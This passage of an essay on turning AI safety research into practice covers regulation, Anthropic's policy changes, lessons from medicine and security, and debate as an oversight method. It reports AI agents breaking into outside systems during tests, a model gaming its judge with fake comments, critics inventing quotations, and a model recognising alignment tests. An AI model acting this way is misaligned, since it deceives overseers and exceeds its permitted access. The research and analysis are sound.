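So far, the laws have most clearly affected companies' documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. All five already had frameworks, so the laws probably affected how detailed the frameworks were more than whether they existed.

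The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The timing suggests that the approaching enforcement date influenced the decision, but Anthropic may have agreed for other reasons.

The changes to internal monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to credit to the law. Both companies announced them in the month when enforcement began, but in response to the break-ins during their own tests. Embedded evaluators also came before any law required them. The proposed FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives, which OpenAI supports, would make them compulsory (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

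There is better evidence that a company's own policy can bring research into use. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for the safeguards its policy would require once a model became dangerous enough. The plans included classifiers that check text as the model writes it and a cascade for reviewing conversations afterwards. Seven months later, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 under this policy. The company credits the policy with getting its departments to cooperate on the work.

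The policy had a similar effect on research into misaligned models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Anthropic's deployed models might act against people's wishes in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that the policy might impose later. Anthropic then promised such reports for clearly more capable models and published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In both cases, though, Anthropic wrote the rule and developed the methods, so neither case is much evidence of how a reluctant company would respond to a law.

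### The planned European investigations

The first major test of the AI Act concerns the break-ins at other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

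Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. The office's requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Researchers have published many methods in these areas, so regulators could learn from the replies which ones the companies use.

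The AI Act may not cover the break-ins at all. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI's break-in happened during an internal test and mostly involved a model not meant for release, so the exemption applies on a literal reading.

The opposing argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real systems. The companies did not intend this, so the dispute is partly about whether a test's design or its effects should count. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the law cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an agent leaves a controlled environment. The Commission said that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident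 separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, replied that this does not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the law needs an update if the exemption does cover such cases.

With a broad exemption, the AI Act would not cover dangerous tests of unreleased models that companies run with safeguards off. It would encourage developers to protect their products, but not to contain and monitor those tests. SB 53 is less open to this objection because the frameworks it requires must also cover a company's internal use of its models.

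Lawyers also disagree about the AI Office's powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the office cannot remove a model from the European market and that fines are its strongest tool. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview lists model recalls as a possible enforcement action.

### Anthropic's deadlines and its weaker promises

A company can also set itself public deadlines. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) lists safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but the company hopes that publishing them will lead its departments to prioritize them.

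One of Anthropic's goals was to build a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September 2026. This technique signs a model's outputs so that the company can check that they came from a particular set of weights. If attackers secretly altered the model, its outputs would fail the check. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems, and in the process began signing all its internal token traffic, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic also completed its automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early.

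Anthropic had only moderate confidence in another goal, which was to include interpretability in its alignment audits. In October 2026 it reported that all its recent system cards contained interpretability evidence. But its researchers had already used interpretability to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the goal existed, so the deadline probably helped to maintain the practice rather than start it.

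Anthropic did not meet every part of its goals. It tested its alignment audits on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than planned. It also stopped routine checks of sampled training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which seems a sensible reason to stop. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording and dates, so outsiders can see that the company postponed part of a project on highly secure research environments from May to September, but Anthropic still sets the goals and judges whether it has met them.

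The roadmap was part of a revision that weakened other commitments. Anthropic had previously indicated that it would pause development or deployment if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes this commitment. Anthropic's promise to protect model weights from theft by hostile states became a recommendation for the whole industry.

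The company also raised the threshold for risks from automated AI research. The old policy required a detailed safety argument once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached this point. The new threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and the company no longer promises the same safety argument once a model reaches it.

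According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave two main reasons for revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. If it slowed down while competitors did not, less responsible companies could take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but came to think that honesty about these constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and the revision did not lower any existing protection. Anthropic also promised to produce regular risk reports and to make a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is similar. This last promise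 could help methods spread, since one company's adoption of a method gives another a reason to follow.

Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a good safety argument. Anthropic has since partly answered this criticism by giving the trust that helps oversee it the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. But the episode shows that a voluntary commitment is least dependable when it becomes expensive, which is when a company would most need it to justify using a costly method.

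### Whether voluntary adoption favours careless developers

Anthropic's first reason resembles a more general argument against relying on voluntary adoption. Its premises are that careful developers adopt more safety methods than careless ones, that these methods slow them down, and that a developer with better models can improve them faster. If so, each new safety method puts careful developers further behind, and the lead passes to a careless developer, which is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Rules that apply to every company would prevent this.

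Suppose two developers are equally advanced and one adopts safeguards that slow its work by 10%. After a year, it is about five weeks behind. If the leader then uses its better models to speed up its research, the gap keeps growing.

Safety methods often do not slow development. Learning from human feedback made models more useful, and Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers to roughly 1%. A 1% delay in development would be about half a week per year. Broad safeguards also allowed Anthropic to release Claude Fable 5 instead of postponing it. However, controls on internal research did slow OpenAI's work.

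Framework scores range from 8% to 34%, which suggests that developers adopt safety methods unevenly. But a company with a weak framework may still adopt tools that require few resources. xAI scored only 16%, yet it used Inspect and adapted Petri. The scores therefore suggest uneven adoption mainly of methods that require many resources.

It is also hard to tell which developers are careful. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest framework scores, but their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies remain among the leaders in AI capabilities, so caution has not yet made them lose that position. This could change if AI systems take over more of AI research and small delays matter more.

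The argument is therefore a good reason to make expensive safeguards compulsory, but not a reason to stop developing cheap ones or adopting them voluntarily. Careful companies can also use it as an excuse to drop almost any costly commitment, by saying they must stay ahead of less responsible rivals. A rule removes the disadvantage only if it also applies to the careless companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, had neither signed the international safety commitments of 2024 nor published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment.

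### The risk of freezing weak methods in place

Compulsory methods can become outdated. If a law had required the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025, companies might have had to keep running it after Anthropic found a design that used much less compute. They would also have had less reason to look for better methods.

Anthropic's first safety policy caused similar problems on a smaller scale. It required new tests every three months, and in 2024 the company missed a deadline by three days because its staff were improving their elicitation methods. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The policy also required a safety margin based on predictions of how a model's abilities would grow, but available techniques did not allow confident predictions.

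Some AI researchers have proposed turning parts of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, into fixed standards. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases were developed under regulators who set goals and let companies show how they meet them. A company should revise its safety case throughout a system's life, and a fixed template would prevent this flexibility.

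However, flexible rules can lead to documents that merely confirm a decision the company has already made, which the same researchers call "paper safety". Outside testing does not solve this problem by itself. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies have to fix the faults that testers find.

A rule could instead specify how well a safeguard must perform. For example, it could require that skilled testers find no universal jailbreak for biological weapons within 2,000 hours, and let the company choose the method, whether a large classifier, a probe or something new. This works only where a good test exists, and test results can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, got a perfect score on alignment tests it had learned to recognise. Regulators would also need enough experts to keep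 the test up to date. The EU unit responsible for frontier models had 36 people when it gained its enforcement powers, according to The Next Web.

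## What medicine, engineering and computer security show about slow adoption

Nobody has counted how much AI safety research reaches practice, but medical researchers have done so for their own field. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) followed 101 articles published in six major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. Each article clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and the study checked how far each idea had moved toward clinical use by October 2002.

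| Stage reached | Ideas | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Promising article | 101 | |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 70% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 26% |
| Wide clinical use | 1 | 20% |

Most of the ideas (74) never reached a published randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of testing in people. Ideas from articles with an industry author reached that stage about eight times as fast (plausible range three to 19). Companies may have joined projects that were already close to a product, so adding an industry author to the other projects might have helped much less.

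Better results in animals did not clearly improve a stroke treatment's chances of reaching human trials. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as those that did not.

### From laboratory to trial, and from trial to routine care

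In medical research, type 1 translation (T1) is the step from a laboratory finding to a treatment that can be tested in people. Type 2 (T2) is the step from a successful trial to routine care. *The Continuing Challenges of Translational Research* describes a newer scheme with a third step, from clinical practice to wider improvements in health.

An idea often fails at T1 because it doesn't work in people. Even a favourable trial can be wrong, as an example from Ioannidis shows. Suppose researchers run small trials of 1,100 treatments, of which 100 work. If the trials detect a real effect 20% of the time, they find 20 of the 100. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, 5% of the 1,000 useless treatments, or 50, also appear to work. Only 20 of the 70 apparent successes, or 29%, are real. A hospital that immediately adopted every treatment with one favourable small trial would mostly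 adopt useless ones, so some of the delay protects patients.

At T2, the treatment works but doctors do not use it routinely, or they use something else that does not work. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) gives examples of both from the treatment of heart attacks. Experts took six years to turn the evidence for clot-dissolving drugs into a standard recommendation. Doctors widely gave lidocaine preventively for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

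The review's title refers to a common claim that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Three separate estimates arrived at 17 years, but they measured different things. One ran from original research to implementation, another traced research on the care of newborn babies through four generations of publications, and a third ran from the discovery of a drug to its sale. The first estimate was the sum of results from separate studies. One of those studies found a delay of six to 13 years, and including that whole range makes the total 17 to 23 years.

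Morris and colleagues found 23 papers on delays in applying research, but only one measured the time until people put a finding into practice. Individual delays also varied widely around the averages. In one set of drug histories, the time from the enabling research to the market ranged from 11 to 67 years.

The delay can also shrink when people want the result badly enough. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written in the first months of the pandemic, examined why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But researchers had worked on the underlying technology for decades, so the delay's length depends heavily on the starting date used.

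Researchers in implementation science test ways of getting proven practices into routine use. In a well-known project that began in Michigan in 2004, intensive care units adopted five familiar precautions against infections from catheters in large veins, such as washing hands and disinfecting the skin. Staff used a checklist, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit regularly received its own infection figures. In the 103 units that reported data, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within 18 months.

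The Michigan project had no control group. During a later programme in England, infections fell at a similar rate in hospitals that had not yet started it. The Michigan result is therefore good evidence that hospitals can sharply reduce these infections with existing knowledge, but weaker evidence that the checklist and feedback caused the whole improvement.

### Seat belts

Engineers can also solve a problem long before most people benefit. Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt at Volvo, which began fitting it in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design for free. The US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968. Yet in the early 1980s only about 14% of Americans in front seats wore one.

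The Australian state of Victoria made wearing a seat belt compulsory in 1970, and New York became the first US state to do so in 1984. Nearly all the other states followed, and about 90% of Americans in front seats now wear belts. Police enforcement and publicity campaigns helped increase seat belt use.

The US road safety agency estimates that a seat belt reduces a front-seat car passenger's risk of dying in a crash by 45%. If 1,000 people would die with nobody wearing a belt, and belt wearers have the same kinds of crashes as everyone else, then belts would save 63 of those people at 14% use and 405 at 90% use. The 1968 rule put belts in nearly every new car, but most of the benefit came only after other rules required people to wear them. An AI company that has a safeguard but leaves it off in its own hacking tests is in a similar position to a 1970s driver who had a seat belt but didn't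 wear it.

### A cheap defence in the compiler

Computer security resembles AI safety more closely, because companies can add defences to products through software updates and attackers adapt to those defences. One of its oldest problems is the buffer overflow. A program written in C or C++ reserves a fixed amount of memory for an input, such as a name, but may not check the input's length. An attacker can take control of the program by sending an input long enough to overwrite the return address, which determines where the program continues.

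*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) added a defence to the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. The compiler places a secret value, called a canary, next to the return address. An overflow that reaches the address also overwrites the canary, and the program stops when it finds the wrong value. Programmers did not have to change their source code.

According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, IBM researchers in Japan copied StackGuard and improved it, and the widely used compiler GCC adopted their version. Microsoft added the same defence to its own compiler in 2003. The makers of a few compilers could then protect software written by programmers who had never heard of the research.

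A serious attack also changed Microsoft's priorities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the Code Red worm exploited a buffer overflow in the company's web server software in July 2001. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. Its staff turned what they learned into a standard development process, which 122 organisations later used in some form. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. This comparison comes from Microsoft and involves two different products, so the new process may not account for the whole drop.

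Many stronger defences remained unused. *SoK*, a 2013 review by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, compared how much various defences slowed programs down. The figures come from the defences' developers, who tested them under different conditions.

| Defence | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown | Deployed in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack: keeps a second copy of return addresses | 5% | 12% | No |
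| WIT: checks where a program writes and which functions it calls | 10% | 25% | No |
| Control-flow integrity: allows only jumps that fit the program's design | 16% | 45% | No |
| SoftBound with CETS: checks every use of memory | 116% | 300% | No |

Szekeres and colleagues concluded that security defences with a performance overhead above roughly 10% rarely become widespread. But they considered the overhead of write integrity testing and control-flow integrity fairly low, and attributed the limited adoption of both to compatibility problems. Both defences had trouble with programs that used unmodified libraries, and a false alarm could crash a working program.

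The reviewers also dismissed new hardware features as unrealistic and considered only software solutions. Eleven years later, *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) described shadow stacks as widely deployed because modern processors have features that make them efficient. Someone who had judged shadow stacks by their use in 2013 would have underestimated them.

Wide use is not good evidence of strong protection either. Canaries are among the weakest defences in the review, because an attacker can discover the secret value or change the return address without altering that value. *SoK*, a more recent review by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, warns that defences against memory errors often fail when the assumptions behind them change.

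### A kernel with a complete proof

The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has much stronger protection because its creators proved that the code does what its specification requires. This rules out buffer overflows in the verified part. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 lines of C code and is about 200,000 lines long.

The main obstacle to wider use was labour rather than speed. The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, and the whole project, including design and programming, took about 25. Roughly nine of the 20 went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and the team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take six. In an early speed test, seL4 needed 224 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel, although the proof did not yet cover the fastest version of the code.

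Changing the code also requires a lot of work on the proof. When the team added a feature that affected less than 5% of the code, repairing the proof took about one person-year, because the change undermined assumptions used throughout it. By contrast, adding canaries to a changed program only requires recompiling it.

Trustworthy Systems later put the cost of producing verified systems at $200 to $400 per line of critical code. At that price, 7,500 lines cost $1.5 million to $3 million, and a program with ten million lines would cost at least $2 billion. The group acknowledged that cost had limited such methods to cases where they were absolutely necessary. One project built the software for a military drone on seL4. AI systems that write proofs are now reducing the labour, so verification may be another defence that spreads once conditions change.

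### How companies treat attacks on machine learning

Researchers have studied attacks on machine learning for over a decade, but companies have been slow to prepare for them. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of such attacks, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the threat "looks futuristic" and was more worried about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware.

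That may have been a reasonable judgement. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 17.2% thought an attack on their systems within a year was likely, and about half thought it unlikely. Only five described something the researchers classified as an attack on machine learning, and two of those doubted it was intentional. People who had experienced an attack or expected one reported more protective measures. Company size made no significant difference.

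However, companies can also see few attacks because they are not looking for them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, and none reported monitoring their models for attacks. Their employers rarely asked them to learn about such attacks, and it was often unclear whether the machine learning team or the security team was responsible. They also had little access to production-ready defences. A newer survey by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, linked a background in security to greater concern about these attacks, but it had only 12 participants.

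The shortage of usable defences may begin in research. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences. Papers from security conferences and journals were more lopsided, with 189 about attacks and 90 about defences. An attack paper only has to show that one system fails, whereas people expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt. Universities are also poorly placed to do the engineering needed to turn a defence into a reliable product. Zhang acknowledges that companies keep some defences private, so the published imbalance may exaggerate the real one.

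Most participants in these surveys worked at organisations that use machine learning, not at frontier developers. Ten of the 28 organisations in the 2020 interviews bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply secure models. If customers generally think this way, frontier developers are in much the same position as compiler makers, because they can protect many customers at once and few customers will add the protection themselves.

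### Which lessons apply to frontier AI

Medicine's delays and failure rates do not apply to frontier AI. A developer can test a safeguard on live traffic without recruiting patients, and Anthropic used a tool related to Activation Oracles within months of that paper. But rapid product cycles add work that seat belts did not require. An activation probe is trained on one model's activations, so the developer has to retrain and test it for the next model, much as the seL4 team had to repair its proof after changing the code.

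The lesson from compilers is more useful when there are only a few possible adopters, because one developer's decision can protect hundreds of millions of people. But it is also harder to apply, because frontier developers have no shared tool like a compiler for adding safeguards, so engineers at each company have to connect a new method to private software. Implementation science also loses much of its statistical power, because there are too few frontier developers for a study like the one that compared 103 intensive care units in Michigan. Researchers could still compare teams or randomly chosen traffic within one company, if the company allowed it.

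The 10% limit on overhead is only a rough guide, since Anthropic deployed its first Constitutional Classifiers despite an estimated overhead of more than 20%. The lesson about compatibility applies more closely to AI. Canaries spread partly because programmers didn't have to change their source code, and developers can similarly add a filter outside a model without changing its weights.

The biggest difference is that the benefit of a safeguard against AI catastrophes is harder to measure. Governments count road deaths every year, so researchers can estimate how many lives seat belts save. Suppose that each of five AI developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that a safeguard would halve that chance. On average, one catastrophe would happen every 20 years without the safeguard and every 40 years with it. Catastrophes would be too rare to show in time whether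 the safeguard worked. Developers can measure its effect on frequent problems such as jailbreaks, but those results may not predict its effect on catastrophes.

Medicine also has institutions that force companies to produce evidence. A company generally cannot sell a new drug without favourable trials, and it may have to compensate patients if the drug harms them, so it has strong reasons to pay for careful testing. AI laws do not yet require a comparable trial of each safeguard. Even with trials and regulators, doctors kept using lidocaine for 25 years without good evidence. An ineffective AI safeguard could stay in use just as long if it were cheap and reassuring.

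Serious incidents prompt companies to adopt safeguards in AI, as they do in computer security. Microsoft changed its practices after Code Red, and OpenAI and Anthropic extended their internal monitoring after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Companies could learn this way because the damage was limited. If a danger could be catastrophic the first time it occurs, they would have to adopt the safeguard before any incident showed they needed it.

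## Whether research for future systems should be judged by present use

Lack of present use is only weak evidence against a safety method meant for AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. But if lack of use never counts against a method, researchers can defend any idea by claiming that it will be useful later.

Those who favour judging research by present use argue that researchers cannot tell progress from error without working on real models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had this problem with sparse autoencoders before it changed its priorities. An unused method is also unlikely to be ready when a company needs it, because nobody has found its faults or built the software to run it. Smith and colleagues warn that each layer of complexity adds code and places for bugs, and that nobody will use a method that is too complicated.

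The argument against judging research by present use is that a method for overseeing systems people cannot check is of little use while people can still check them. If researchers get credit only for what a company can adopt this year, they will choose small improvements to existing safeguards, and nobody will have prepared for the harder problem. Paul Christiano, who helped invent learning from human feedback, made a related argument in 2016. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, quotes his view that companies might build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas, and without learning anything that made it easier to align. He therefore thought it unreasonable to put off the problem until such systems existed.

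### How debate could help a weaker judge

Debate is a good test of these arguments because Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, years before language models could do it well. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Developers can use the verdicts as rewards in training. Its proponents hope that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, because an opponent can point out the flaw in a false argument.

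Suppose a model gives a wrong total for 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to check only one of them. The opponent asks for the subtotals of the two halves. If they add up to the wrong total, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the opponent asks for the subtotals of that half's two halves. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can look up.

According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), debate has formal guarantees that favour the truth even against much stronger opponents, but only under idealised assumptions. A dishonest debater might make an argument too tangled for the judge to evaluate, or exploit the judge's biases.

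In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, debates between skilled people helped judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. A strict standard of present use would have rejected debate then, five years after it was proposed, partly because the available models were poor debaters. In 2024, debates between language models helped judges when only the debaters could read the source text. Results were mixed when judges could read it too, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judges lacked.

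### Training with debate at Google DeepMind

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for debate as a training method. The team at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics questions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results, because debate is meant for tasks where nobody has them.

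In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. If six votes were favourable, the reward was 0.75. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a critique before the vote and received the remaining 0.25. Both roles used the same weights, so the model learned to solve problems and to criticise solutions at the same time.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Debate largely prevented this. The table shows the highest accuracy on questions outside the training set.

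| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with training on known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of about two percentage points is modest. Accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak during training, which matters more because a developer without known answers could not tell when to stop.

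The researchers also measured how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones. Plain accuracy can hide a decline when most answers are right, so they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. If a judge accepts 70 of these and 15 of the 25 wrong ones, its accuracy is 80% and its MCC is 0.40. If it later accepts all the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 76%, but its MCC falls to 0.17. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

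Debate worked only after the team restricted the critic. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably lead the critic to fool the judge by default. They also cite a concurrent experiment in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The team discovered the need for a word limit by training a real model, which supports the case for working with real models.

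Debate worked less well with an even weaker judge, which could not reason before answering. Letting the solver reply to the critique nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. But in the transcripts, critics facing the weaker judge often invented quotations from the solution.

Kenton and colleagues describe their work as an early research result and name no product that uses it. Debate therefore gets at most the lowest grade, "tried on a frontier model", and even that is generous because a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model barely counts as frontier in August 2026.

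### When a critic improves the judge's verdict

Another experiment, which involved no training, found a condition that seems to predict when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming and logic problems. A critic, free to agree or disagree, responded to each answer, and a weaker model then judged the answer. For comparison, the strong model also defended its answers without a critic.

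The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. The solve rates show how often each model could solve the problems alone.

| Debater (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Task | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Logic | +14.0 points |
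| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Programming | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A developer could measure both before using debate. The difference in solve rates does not explain when debate helped, because it is almost the same for the larger Qwen pair (8.5 points) as for the gpt-oss pair (8.7 points). Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable to a single critique, so using only one would make the method less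 expensive.

People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people took part in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but it did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements.

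This is a real gain, but guessing would give 50%. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the subject. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges varied. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

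These mixed results for AI judges do not contradict Google DeepMind's. Carro and colleagues tested whether one debate corrects a judge's belief, while Kenton and colleagues tested whether a judge stays reliable when a model is learning to exploit it. Debate might help keep a judge reliable against such a model even if it rarely does much to correct the judge's beliefs.

### The dispute over marginal improvements

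The DeepMind interpretability team's December 2025 announcement started an argument about what kind of safety research is worth doing. The commenter who had objected that breakthroughs can rarely be planned also complained that a generation of safety researchers had become "marginalist", working, for example, on inexpensive measures that AI companies might accept on a small safety budget. It looked to the commenter as if everyone had given up on solving the problem.

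The participant who had defended gradual improvements replied that some people believe such work can reduce the risk substantially. A third participant did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental work could greatly reduce the risk.

The commenter then conceded that "marginalist" covered two separate complaints. One was that some researchers no longer try to make models more aligned and instead produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. The other was that those who do try mostly use engineering, meaning methods that might work, instead of science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. A sign of the scientific approach is that people would know in advance whether a solution works.

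This requirement is the main point of disagreement. The participant who defended incremental work listed several methods that could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, including AI control and amplified oversight, which includes debate, but accepted that people might not know beforehand that they had succeeded. The commenter replied that relying on such methods means relying on luck, and that engineering work can also do harm. The defender thought that any part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that incremental work was still clearly beneficial on average.

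The defender also argued that the value of small improvements depends on how likely success already is. The S-shaped curve P = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) illustrates this, where P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and x is the total quality of preparation. If x is 0, P is 50%, and raising x by 0.4 increases P to 60%. If x is −5, the same improvement raises P only from 0.7% to 1.0%. Someone who considers the situation nearly hopeless therefore has reason to look for a breakthrough. But the commenter put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, where small improvements should help considerably.

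That is a good argument unless the uncertainty is between two cases in which small improvements do little, such as a 70% chance that things will go well anyway and a 30% chance that they are almost certain to go badly. Nobody in the exchange had strong evidence about which view of the uncertainty is right. Another participant also questioned the alternative, pointing out that open-ended curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

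The history of debate gives each side some support. Debate began as an idea with a theory behind it and no immediate use, as the commenter would want, but much of what researchers now know about its weaknesses comes from engineering.

### Four tests other than adoption

Researchers working on future systems can reasonably ask for their methods to be judged by a test other than present use, but it should be a test the methods could fail.

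The researcher could state the condition under which the method becomes useful. "When AI is much more capable" is too vague because nobody could show that the condition had been met. Debate meets this standard fairly well, since Elasky and colleagues offer a measurable condition. The critic must judge answers better than the judge does, and the judge must check what the critic claims.

The method should also succeed on a stand-in task that resembles the future problem but can be studied now. Smith and colleagues suggest that researchers ask whether success would make them believe the larger goal was closer. For instance, researchers can imitate the oversight of a superhuman system by letting only a weaker model, not themselves, read a model's outputs. The Google DeepMind experiment has a similar design. Its success is good evidence about mathematics, but much weaker evidence about value judgements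 or open-ended research, where a persuasive falsehood may be harder to expose.

Testing a method on successively larger models, as was done for automatically discovered training methods, would show whether it is likely to last. Debate has not passed such a test. Kenton and colleagues varied the strength of the judge but trained only one size of model. Elasky and colleagues found encouraging benefits in their most capable pairs, but the tasks also differed. They cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success declined in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

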